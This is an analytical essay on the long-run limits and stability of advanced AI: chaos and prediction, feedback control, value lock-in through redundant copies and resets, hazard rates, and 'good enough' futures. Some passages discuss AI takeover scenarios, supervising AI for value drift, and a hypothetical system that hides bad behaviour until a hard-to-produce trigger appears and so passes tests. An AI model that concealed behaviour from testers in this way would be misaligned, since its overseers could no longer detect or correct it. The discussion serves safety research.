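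AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has applied chaos theory to the limits of superintelligence. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and separated by gaps *L* of 5 cm. Two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart strike a disk at slightly different angles and leave it in directions that differ by at least 2*d*/*R*. After crossing the gap, they are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart. With these measurements, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5.

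An error of 10<sup>−10</sup> metres in the ball's initial position, about the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball could miss a disk that it was predicted to hit in the centre. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces, however good its simulation and equipment.

The exact number is open to question. Heninger treats atomic precision as a limit set by quantum mechanics, but the uncertainty principle alone would allow an 80-gram ball a precision of about 10<sup>−17</sup> metres, enough to predict ten more bounces. That ten-million-fold gain in precision would still less than double the length of the forecast.

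*Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) concludes that even unlimited intelligence would not bring unlimited skill. For example, detailed weather simulations are less accurate than historical averages for the same place when forecasting more than about ten days ahead. A superintelligence might still predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how often it rains in June, but in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

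AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that some human behaviour may also be impossible to predict. It reports that errors in predicting chaotic activity in neurons typically grow substantially in less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even the best possible copy would soon diverge from the original. The article therefore dismisses stories in which an AI confined to a computer takes over the world by saying one carefully chosen sentence that sets off a long chain of events, because the chain would at some point pass through something unpredictable.

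AI Impacts does not conclude that superintelligence would be harmless. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that people helped by narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligence over long periods, when no one can predict events in detail. AI Impacts considers this unlikely, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems.

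### Steering without forecasting

Heninger writes that without prediction, "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well." This holds for a plan fixed in advance, but few people steer that way. A driver can reach a destination without being able to predict at the start how far they will turn the wheel an hour later.

Touchette and Lloyd show how repeated correction can control chaos, using a method that Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke proposed in 1990. A controller waits until a chaotic system comes near a target point and then keeps it there with small nudges. Suppose that errors double at each step and the controller must hold the system within a range of 1 mm. Before each step, it must measure the system's position to within half a millimetre. It then nudges the system so that this half-millimetre range lands on the target when the step stretches it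 to 1 mm. One bit of information per step is enough, and the controller never needs to predict more than one step ahead.

A controller without feedback would fail at once, because errors grow whatever it does. Feedback makes the system's sensitivity to small changes useful, since a small push can have a large effect.

The information need not take much energy either. At room temperature, Landauer's limit would allow one joule to erase about 3.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits, enough to control one such system at one bit per second for about ten trillion years. Real sensors and motors use far more energy, but the energy needed for the information is not a serious obstacle to controlling a single quantity.

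Controlling a system with many parts takes more information, because errors can grow in many directions at once. It takes less if the goal is only to control some overall property. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), for example, applies the theory to reducing drag in turbulent flow along a wall. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports that researchers have also extended the limits on feedback to controllers that act repeatedly.

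An agent can also choose situations that are easier to predict. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that returns it to them, which keeps it away from the disks. City planners try to keep traffic flowing smoothly for a similar reason. The designer of a long-lived civilisation could prefer institutions and machines whose behaviour doesn't depend on small accidents.

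*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that humans also live among chaotic systems, so the argument from chaos would wrongly imply that they can't be much more capable than other animals. The objection rebuts the claim that chaos alone would prevent a superintelligence from greatly outperforming people. It doesn't affect the narrower claim that some particular skills have low ceilings, which the pinball calculation supports.

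An outcome is sometimes easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the chess engine Stockfish as an example. Predicting all of Stockfish's moves would require playing at least as well as it does, but anyone can predict that it will beat them, because it can reach a winning position in many ways and will find one whatever they do.

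The comparison with Stockfish depends on the rules of chess, which define winning, and on the engine's record, which shows that it can win. For a superintelligence, the same reasoning supports only the prediction that it will get what it aims for in areas where skill makes a difference. If its goal is slightly wrong, greater ability makes the wrong result more certain. The argument therefore reduces the worry about whether a capable agent could reach a good future, but not about whether it would aim for one.

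### Where correction fails

Feedback works only while the controller can observe the system and act on it in time. If a correction arrives after a delay *d*, the error has grown by a factor of *e*<sup>λ*d*</sup>, where λ is the error's growth rate. When errors double every day, a ten-day delay turns a millimetre into a metre, and a thirty-day delay turns it into a thousand kilometres. AI Impacts similarly argues that people might partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but only if they adjusted their efforts daily. Signals between stars take years, so an agent could not steer anything that changes this quickly from another star and would have to rely on local controllers.

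A reader replying to Heninger and Johnson applies this to manipulation. If an AI needed constant contact to keep someone under its influence, a retreat into nature might free them. That would protect people only if the AI could not make lasting changes to what they want.

Some errors also can't be corrected afterward. A thermostat can reheat a room that got too cold, but an agent can't reverse extinction. Lock-in may be nearly as final, since it can remove the people or institutions that would have noticed the mistake. An agent has to foresee such errors to prevent them, so the limits on forecasting apply in full. The best it can do is stay well away from the conditions that make them possible.

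An equal opponent can also undo the agent's corrections as fast as the agent makes them. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses by tossing a fair coin has a 50% chance of winning, however intelligent the other player is. Another reader of Heninger and Johnson suggests that an agent could protect itself in the same way, by basing decisions on random numbers its rival can't influence. The reader adds that a nearby agent with faster feedback could cancel out the interventions of a much more intelligent one.

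Unpredictability helps much less against a far stronger opponent. Someone who chooses chess moves at random is very hard to predict and still loses to Stockfish. Chaos in human brains would therefore give humans little protection from a superintelligence that had many ways to achieve its goals and didn't need to know exactly what people would do.

Neither of two similarly able superintelligences could count on winning against the other. But Wolpert's theorems don't prevent them from cooperating. In the example of near-perfect mutual prediction, the settings that cause errors are rare, and two agents with compatible goals could try to keep them rare by making their plans easy to check. Agents with opposed goals would have a reason to make theirs hard to check.

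## The case that goals could be kept stable for billions of years

Feedback can hold a system near a target only while the controller keeps the same target, and over billions of years the controller might change. Value drift is a gradual, unintended change in a system or institution's goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that people could use AI to prevent it. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think people could then build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They claim only that this is technically feasible, not that anyone will do it or ought to.

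Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) discusses why past governments have not lasted. Some lost wars, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after twelve years. Others changed when a leader died, or fell because their own soldiers joined a coup. AI systems don't age, and a government with an army and police of loyal AI systems wouldn't depend on human supporters. Ageing may matter less than it seems, though. The report mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

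### Storing a goal in a mind

Written rules are too short to settle every new case. Nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a technology that appeared two thousand years later, because they didn't record enough of their views.

Finnveden and colleagues propose storing goals in minds instead. One option is whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, which later generations could question about any dilemma. Another is an AI that has spent a long time discussing difficult cases with an institution's founders. The goal could be as simple as a ban on certain weapons or as complex as always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted. Either mind is a large computer file, so preserving the goal becomes partly a problem of preserving data.

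### How many copies it takes

Cosmic rays and faulty parts occasionally flip a bit in a computer's memory. The simplest protection is to keep an odd number of copies and go by the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others.

| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | about 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | about 1 in 3 million |

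The risk that a majority of copies is wrong falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. If each copy is wrong with probability *p*, where *p* is below ½, the majority of *N* copies is wrong with probability at most *a*<sup>*N*</sup>, where *a* = 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)). For *p* = 1%, *a* is about 0.2, so each extra pair of copies lowers this limit by a factor of about 25.

The same method protects a long computation. The computer performs each step *N* times and passes on the most common result. If there are *w* steps, the chance that any majority is wrong is at most *w* × *a*<sup>*N*</sup>. To keep this below a chosen level ε, it is enough to have

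*N* ≥ ln(*w*/ε) / ln(1/*a*).

The number of copies therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the whole computation takes about *w* log *w* operations instead of *w*. For a 1% chance of any failure, 33 copies are enough for 10<sup>20</sup> steps and 61 are enough for 10<sup>40</sup>. These figures assume that the parts that count the votes never fail. John von Neumann showed in 1952 how to remove that assumption, as long as failures are rare enough.

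A reader of the online version asked how much extra storage a petabyte of data (8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits) would need to keep the chance of any error in a billion years below 1%. Finnveden answered using an error rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> per bit per day. In the proposed scheme, the computer stores several copies of each bit, compares them once a day, and resets them all to the majority value.

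With a single copy of a petabyte of data, each bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without an error. With three copies, each bit is almost certain to survive, but a petabyte has so many bits that a million or more would still go wrong. With five copies, the chance that the whole petabyte survives without an error is about 99.99%.

Accidents can also destroy a whole building, so Finnveden adds copies at five sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of being destroyed on any day, and engineers replace a lost site within a day, there is a 99.96% chance that the five are never all lost at once over a billion years. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of the five sites takes 25 petabytes. By the same method, a trillion years would take seven copies at each of seven sites, or 49 petabytes, which is about twice the storage. The chance of losing anything would then be below one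 in a million.

Another reader wondered whether an institution that used 96% of its storage for spare copies would lose out to less careful competitors. Finnveden replied that protecting every file this way would be a serious handicap, but that protecting a few crucial ones, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would take few resources.

### When copies fail together

All these figures depend on errors being independent. If a meteor hits a computer, every copy inside it fails at once, which is why the scheme needs distant sites. But some events could affect all the sites. If a disaster that destroys all five had a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening each day, it alone would create a 31% chance of losing everything over a billion years, compared with 0.04% if the sites failed independently. Adding more sites of the same kind wouldn't help. A fault in the software that every site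 uses would be just as dangerous.

The scheme also needs a working civilisation. Error correction can't save a hard drive that has lost its magnetism, so someone has to supply electricity and keep replacing old equipment. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe. They expect an AI civilisation to be much hardier. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, and machines could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared. The Sun will probably consume the Earth in 7 to 8 billion years, so an institution would have to move to last longer than that.

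### What learning does to a goal

Error correction ensures that a program runs as written. But an AI that learns is designed to change as it runs, so its goal could change even on a computer that makes no errors.

An AI's goal would be in little danger of drifting if the AI kept it in a separate file that learning never altered. Humans don't seem to work this way. Their values are spread over many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and new experiences can change any of them. Finnveden and colleagues can't rule out that AGI will be similar.

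Even a separate file might not be enough, because a goal refers to things in the world, and the AI may revise its ontology, its model of what exists. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. Suppose an agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the agent has to work out what its goal now means.

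De Blanc tests a method for translating goals on a simple case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The method looks for the translation between the two models that lets each predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible. It matches the two ends correctly, and treats the new middle position as about half the old second position and half the old third. Under the translated goal, the agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

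The translation works less well for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old second position, the same translation would give the new second position a value of 1 and the new middle one about 0.5, although nothing in the original goal implied that the middle position was half as good. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it takes too much computation for large models. It handles a corridor that is one position too short, but not the discovery that an important concept, such as a person or happiness, was confused from the start.

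In Tegmark's example, an AI with the goal of saving souls discovers that there are none, which leaves its goal undefined. Other goals may also become undefined, because a capable agent has a reason to keep improving its model of the world. Only goals stated in purely physical terms, such as an amount of energy or an arrangement of particles, are certain to stay well defined, and Tegmark knows of none that is also desirable. Maximising the amount of consciousness in the universe might be definable, for example, but it could favour ten billion people in agony over nine billion happy ones.

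Tegmark adds that an agent that understands itself might choose to subvert its goal, just as people use contraceptives although evolution shaped them to reproduce. But people never had the goal of spreading their genes. They wanted sex, and contraception lets them have it without children. The example shows that a process that shapes an agent can fail to give it the intended goal, which is an alignment problem, but it doesn't show that an agent will abandon a goal it has. The ontological problem is more serious, because an agent could be completely loyal to its goal and still not know what the goal requires.

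### Resets, votes and supervision

An institution can restart old minds as often as needed. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that for difficult cases, it should start fresh copies of its original judges, who have had no time to drift. The copies would learn only what they need for the case. They would hear the evidence in different orders, and could advise on how to brief the other copies. They would then compare their conclusions and discuss any differences.

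AI systems that do everyday work need more experience, so the institution can't reset them constantly. It could have less experienced copies supervise and regularly test them. For example, a researcher might spend years on a problem, while a supervisor who had spent only days on it approved each new design. If a summary of the researcher's plans shocked the less experienced copies, that would be a warning that its values had drifted.

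Tests can miss a system that behaves badly only when it sees something the testers can't produce. For example, it could behave well until it sees the prime factors of a particular enormous number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising systems closely whenever an unfamiliar input of this kind appears, and examining their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. Testing is easier if the institution never builds anything more capable than its testers. An institution that wanted better AI would have to justify trusting successors it couldn't fully predict, which is where the Löbian obstacle arises.

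Majority votes protect against random drift for the same reason they protect against random bit flips. If five judges each have an independent 1% chance of misjudging a case, the majority will be wrong in about one in 100,000 cases. But if all five share a weakness and hear an argument that exploits it, they will all make the same mistake.

A reader's comment on *AGI and Lock-in* describes a civilisation committed to creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument for a new design of mind that seems to produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument relies on a flaw in reasoning that the civilisation's AI systems share, and the new minds don't produce what the founders wanted, but the change passes every check. Fixing the original design in advance wouldn't be a good solution, since that design might already be poor.

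Finnveden broadly agrees that this is an open problem for any civilisation that keeps thinking about its values, but expects competent ones to succeed if they review arguments carefully and stay open-minded. Alternatively, an institution could stop thinking about its values by forbidding philosophy, halting technological progress and choosing safe but inferior options whenever a case was unclear. Finnveden says this would probably be a bad idea. The reader replies that how much value lock-in sacrifices matters more than whether it is possible, because a method that kept goals stable by giving up 99% of the future's potential value would be a very poor choice. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill likewise warns that locking in today's best guesses could make errors permanent before anyone notices them.

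### What the plan takes for granted

The plan works only if people can build AI systems with the intended goals. Finnveden and colleagues assume that this will eventually be possible. They think their version of the alignment problem is easier than the usual one, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods without fear of competition. In the comments, Finnveden points out that even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is very pessimistic about alignment, doesn't consider it impossible in principle. Yudkowsky thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

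No such textbook exists, and as of December 2026, methods for aligning and monitoring AI systems are still imperfect. If people build AGI before they solve alignment, error correction and resets could preserve a mistaken goal just as effectively as the intended one.

Finnveden and colleagues also assume a dominant institution that no other power on Earth can challenge militarily or economically. To stay dominant, it would need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or settling space without permission. They expect surveillance to be affordable even if one AI watched each person all the time. In 2022, it cost about ten dollars an hour to rent computer chips that could perform perhaps as many operations per second as a human brain. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, and note that the institution could let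 people change its policies by voting.

MacAskill argues that a single dominant power may not be necessary. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he describes countries signing treaties that AI systems on both sides would enforce. Each side would need some way to verify that the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty. A balance of power could also last if defending a star system is much easier than conquering one, because whoever settled each star first could then keep it indefinitely.

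Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that stability is possible for a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could avoid drift by stagnating completely. They also think their arguments about storing information and suppressing threats are solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but can't show that they have found every possible source of drift.

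For a trillion years, they name three things that could end the institution's rule:

- an encounter with an alien civilisation, which might already be stronger
- the exhaustion of usable resources
- a physical event that affects the whole universe, such as a Big Rip.

They consider aliens the most likely of these. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they regard a probability of at least 20% as fairly well supported. Both estimates are only of whether such a society is possible. The chance that people build one is lower, and the chance that they build one with good values is lower still.

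### The arithmetic of lasting

The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance per year that something which has lasted until now fails. If the hazard rate at time *t* is *h*(*t*), the chance of lasting until time *T* is

*S*(*T*) = exp(−∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *h*(*t*) d*t*).

The integral adds up the hazard over the whole period. If *h* is constant, the integral is *hT*, which grows without limit, so failure is eventually certain. For an even chance of lasting 10<sup>12</sup> years, *hT* must equal ln 2, or about 0.69, so *h* must be about 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> per year. Rates that sound very low can still be far too high. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a forum post, gives the example of a 0.001% chance of extinction every thousand years. The chance of lasting a billion years is then only about 0.0045%.

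A falling hazard can give a very different result. Each row of this table starts with a hazard of 0.1% per year.

| How the hazard changes | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Falls in proportion to 1/(*t* + 100 years) | 79% | 40% | 10% |
| Halves every 100 years | 87% | 87% | 87% |

In the last row, the integral never exceeds 0.144, so the civilisation has an 87% chance of never failing. In the middle row, the hazard falls towards zero, but too slowly to keep the integral bounded. The integral grows very slowly but without limit, so the chance of survival approaches zero.

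Error correction can make the hazard from wrong majorities fall fast enough to keep its total over all time finite. In the example where each copy has a 1% chance of error, adding two copies every time an institution's age increased tenfold would reduce this hazard about 25-fold each time. Going from an age of one hundred years to a trillion would take only twenty extra copies. Extra copies don't prevent failures that affect all the copies at once, so the long-run outcome depends on those failures.

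### Whether the hazard would fall

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that humanity's risks will fall as far as optimists need. Thorstad's arguments are about extinction and similar catastrophes, but they apply here because a civilisation has to survive to keep its goals. *High risk, low reward* examines the idea that humanity is in a "time of perils", when risk is high but will soon drop sharply. At a 20% risk per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two dangerous centuries, an 11% chance of surviving ten and about a 0.001% chance of surviving fifty. The risk afterwards also has to be extremely low. Thorstad's most favourable example uses 0.01% per century, which gives an average survival time of about a million years.

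Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting such a drop are weak. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser and more united. But China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either of them has now. Thorstad argues that the risk would have to fall by far more than a factor of seven. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that new technology causes most of the danger, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, equipment for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it.

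Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also criticises writers who consider the total risk over a long period but ignore the risk in each part of it. Even a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years requires an average risk of less than one in two million per century.

Uncertainty about the hazard weakens this argument. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* compares the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% per year with the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that the true figure is at least ten times lower. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the average chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, because the chance is almost zero at the higher rate and 37% at the lower one. Over long periods, nearly all the chance of survival comes from the lowest rates that might be true. If there is a 5% chance that the hazard will fall quickly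 enough to leave an 87% chance of permanent survival, the overall chance is at least 4%, however dangerous the other possibilities are.

Thorstad also sets aside the argument that AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under a single power capable of managing it. Finnveden and colleagues make a similar argument, so Thorstad's objections make their plan more important but don't show whether it would work.

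MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process by which a government might reduce its hazard step by step. Leaders who are secure for ten years use the time to make themselves secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. Lasting a trillion years would take 37 of these terms. If each term carried a 1% risk of failure, the chance of completing them all would be 69%. But the hazard would then fall only in proportion to 1/*t*, roughly as in the middle row of the table, so failure would eventually be certain. If the risk also halved from one term to the next, the total risk of failure would never exceed 2%.

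MacAskill expects uncertainty about the value of the future, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI taking control from humans. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts his argument that such events could have lasting effects, but objects that he gives no evidence that anyone could predict whether they would make the future better or worse on average.

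The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical of lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he responds to an earlier book by MacAskill and argues that immortality doesn't bring stable values. Cities, firms and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software never dies either, but it "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that one AI system or organisation would take over the world, and thinks that immortal beings could easily keep competing with one another.

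Hanson is right that immortality is not enough to keep goals stable, but Finnveden and colleagues also rely on restarting minds and testing them thousands of times, which firms can't do with their founders or employees. The comparison with software is harder to answer. Old programs usually stop working because the systems around them change, even when every bit of the program stays the same. A mind from a billion years ago might likewise fail in a world it no longer understood, and teaching it about that world would bring back the risk that its goals could drift.

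Competition also threatens the long-term stability of goals. Holden Karnofsky, whose earlier writing on lock-in Finnveden and colleagues cite, lists lock-in as a weak point in his own argument that this may be the most important century. Finnveden accepts that rivalry between several powers could prevent lock-in, but thinks the rivals might agree on a lasting compromise or each become too secure to attack.

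Even a power that ruled the Earth unopposed might eventually meet aliens. Hanson expects competition from them in roughly a billion years, and Finnveden and colleagues also give a timescale of billions of years. If dark energy is constant, the expansion of the universe will eventually isolate each group of galaxies, and an institution that controls its whole group by then will never face an outside rival again. After that, only internal problems and physical disasters could threaten it.

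### Twenty billion settlements

A civilisation that spreads through the affectable universe might settle as many as 20 billion galaxies. Whether spreading out makes it safer depends on what happens when one settlement fails.

Suppose each of the 20 billion settlements independently has a chance *q* of failing during its lifetime, and a single failure ruins them all. The civilisation then succeeds with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>20,000,000,000</sup>, or about exp(−2 × 10<sup>10</sup> *q*). For at least an even chance of success, *q* has to be below about 3.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. Over a lifetime of 10<sup>12</sup> years, this means a constant hazard below about 3.5 × 10<sup>−23</sup> per year for each settlement, which is 20 billion times lower than a lone settlement would need for the same odds.

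If failures stay local, and each successful galaxy adds the same value while a failed one adds none, the expected loss is the fraction *q*. With *q* = 1%, about 200 million of the 20 billion galaxies fail, and the civilisation keeps 99% of the value. If one failure ruined everything, the civilisation would have essentially no chance of success.

In intermediate cases, where failures spread only within groups of *g* settlements, the expected share lost is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*g*</sup>. If *q* is one in a million, the expected loss is one millionth for separate settlements, about 0.1% for groups of a thousand, and 63% for groups of a million. Dividing a civilisation into small groups that can't spread failures to one another may therefore reduce the expected loss more than making each settlement a hundred times more reliable.

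Separation doesn't protect settlements from mistakes they all start with. If there is a 1% chance that the original AI has a flaw that will eventually ruin every copy, the expected loss is at least 1% however far apart the copies are. The best time to remove such a flaw is before the first probes leave.

### Failures that could spread

The most extreme physical example is vacuum decay. Empty space contains the Higgs field, which gives particles such as electrons their mass. Calculations based on the measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that this field may not be in its lowest-energy state. If so, a tiny region of space could drop into a lower-energy state by chance. The region would grow at almost the speed of light and destroy every atom in its path without useful warning.

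If no unknown particles affect the calculation, the expected wait for vacuum decay is so long that the risk over a trillion years is negligible. Unknown particles might make the vacuum completely stable or shorten the wait. The risk wouldn't fall as a civilisation gained experience, unless its own experiments were somehow the cause. Error correction couldn't reduce this risk either, so it would set a minimum for the total risk.

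People or machines could also spread failures between settlements. A settlement whose AI had turned hostile might send out armed, self-copying probes. A persuasive but false argument could travel by radio and mislead every AI that shared the same weakness. MacAskill's essay mentions probes that would build radio telescopes at their destinations to receive further instructions. This link would let the founders correct their mistakes, but a corrupted headquarters could also use it to mislead every settlement at once. Settlements could protect themselves by first testing each new instruction on a few isolated copies of their AI, or by ignoring any instruction that conflicts with a short list of permanent rules.

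The expansion of space limits all of these threats, because none of them can travel faster than light. A bubble of vacuum decay that formed in our galaxy today could eventually reach the whole affectable universe. By Ord's figures for delayed departures, one that formed here 10 billion years from now could reach only about a fifth of it, and one that formed after 150 billion years could never leave the Local Group. Galaxies on opposite edges of the affectable universe are already too far apart to ever affect each other. A single failure could therefore ruin everything only if it happened early and near where the probes set out, or if they carried its cause with them.

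## The case that a partly good future is good enough

A civilisation whose failures stay local can lose some of its galaxies and keep most of its value. Some writers take a similar attitude to building superintelligence, and think people should aim for good odds instead of certainty, or for a very good future instead of the best one.

### Better odds instead of a guarantee

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, doubt that anyone can guarantee that an advanced AI will be Friendly, meaning that it acts for the benefit of humans. They think a proof would probably need major advances in mathematics, a precise definition of Friendliness, and an accurate model of the world.

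Goertzel and Pitt deny that this leaves only a choice between holding AI back and rushing into the unknown. Designers can still try to make a Friendly outcome "significantly more likely than not". They could, for example:

- teach an AI ethics through practice, with people correcting it in real situations, as well as through rules
- give it a few stable top-level goals and let it derive the rest
- keep the early stages of self-improvement slow and involve people closely
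- create a community of AIs with similar ethics, so that the others can correct one that goes wrong
- bring together people with opposed views to work out values that all of them can accept.

Goertzel and Pitt know these measures have gaps. For example, a community of AIs could not restrain a member that suddenly became far more intelligent than the rest. Goertzel and Pitt also think it is impossible to estimate how much their proposals would improve the odds of success. This is a serious weakness, because a plan that raises those odds from 50% to 51% counts as an improvement, as does one that raises them to 99%.

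Each extra percentage point of success is worth the same, so the case for trying doesn't depend on reaching 100%. But a proposal also has to do better than the alternatives. The last of the nine proposals is to develop advanced AI sooner, before people who care less about ethics do. If a delay would have given researchers time to make AI much safer, developing it sooner could lose more than the other eight proposals gain.

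### Bostrom's OK outcome

Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. One reason for the rule is that such a catastrophe would be an enormous loss. Another is that likely futures may fall into two groups, very good and very bad, because civilisations that become good enough might gradually approach the best possible course. Forethought interprets this to mean that a civilisation able to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%.

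One economic argument for this idea is that people's wishes for themselves tend to level off as they get richer, but their wish to do good may not. Suppose someone gets ln *x* units of satisfaction from spending *x* on themselves and *y*/1000 from spending *y* on doing good. Once they have spent 1,000 on themselves, they get more satisfaction from spending the rest on doing good. Someone with a billion to spend would therefore spend 99.9999% of it on doing good, even though they care only weakly about others.

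Forethought replies that people may be wrong about what is good and spend their fortunes on ever more temples to a favoured god. Some people also have selfish desires that have no limit, such as living as long as possible. A dictator who controlled everything might learn what is right and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out.

If intermediate futures are possible, maxipok can give bad advice. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if people avoid one. If a catastrophe has zero value, an action that changes these from *P*<sub>0</sub> and *K*<sub>0</sub> to *P*<sub>1</sub> and *K*<sub>1</sub> changes the expected value by

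(*P*<sub>1</sub> − *P*<sub>0</sub>)*K*<sub>0</sub> + *P*<sub>1</sub>(*K*<sub>1</sub> − *K*<sub>0</sub>).

Under Maxipok, only the change in *P* counts. In the bioweapons example, the strong world government gains 0.01 by preventing extinction but loses 0.05 by making the future worse. Following Maxipok would still mean choosing it, which Forethought's *Against Maxipok* describes as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

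If the bioweapons had a 20% chance of killing everyone, the world government would gain 0.20 and still lose only 0.05, so maxipok would give the right answer. The rule therefore works best when people can reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than they can change the future in other ways. Bostrom accepts that the idea of existential risk is less useful if futures vary continuously from bad to good.

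### Common-sense utopia and easygoing liberalism

Many people would consider Forethought's common-sense utopia a good enough future. It has a hundred billion happy and free people, a restored Earth, a wide range of cultures, science that advances without endangering anyone, and very little suffering among animals or artificial minds. Forethought calls the view that this world would be at least mostly great "easygoing liberalism". On this view, what matters is that people can live the lives they want, so the designers of an AI would not have to decide which religion, art or kind of family is best.

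The target is still not trivial to hit. Wealth and freedom alone don't end wars or protect animals, and an AI that ignored either problem would miss it.

The main objection is that a society can contain a terrible wrong that its members don't recognise. Forethought points out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and that even the victims often didn't see these as wrong. A world in which everyone gets what they want could have flaws of its own, such as mistreating digital minds. The description of common-sense utopia rules out the worst of these, but people can only rule out wrongs they have thought of.

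### When more resources add little value

Defenders of easygoing liberalism also have to explain why it would hardly matter if people left the rest of the universe unused. One explanation is that extra resources add less and less value, but whether this is enough depends heavily on how quickly the returns diminish.

Suppose a best feasible future would have a common-sense utopia around each of the roughly 10<sup>22</sup> stars in the affectable universe. The table gives the share of that value a smaller civilisation would achieve.

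| How value grows with the number of star systems, *n* | One star system | One galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to *n* | 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> | 1 in 20 billion |
| As the square root of *n* | 1 in 100 billion | 0.0007% |
| As the logarithm of 1 + *n* | 1.4% | 53% |
| As (9<sup>*n*</sup> − 1)/(9<sup>*n*</sup> + 1) | 80% | almost 100% |

Diminishing returns alone are therefore not enough to make this case. Even if value grew logarithmically, so that each doubling of a large civilisation added the same amount, a single utopia would have only 1.4% of the value of the best future.

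The formula in the last row is an example of what Forethought calls bounded total utilitarianism. Views of this kind add up everyone's wellbeing and then apply a function that always rises but never exceeds a fixed limit. Here, one utopia is worth 0.8, two are worth 0.976, and any further utopias can add only 0.024 in total. A civilisation with half the wellbeing of one utopia would still be worth 0.5, enough to count as mostly great.

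This works only if the limit lies in a fairly narrow range. If it is too high, a single utopia is again far from the best. If it is so low that the present world has nearly reached it, people have little reason to work for a better future.

Bounded views also make the value of a civilisation depend on what exists elsewhere. With the formula above, a common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 in an otherwise empty universe, but adds only about 0.002 if distant aliens already have three such utopias. Forethought finds it absurd that the lives of aliens nobody will ever meet should affect what people ought to do today. It also argues that most bounded views are fussy.

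### A tiny chance of the best

The strongest motive for accepting a bounded view is to avoid fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous good to the certainty of a smaller but still very large one. Forethought illustrates it with a choice between two options:

- a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise
- a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

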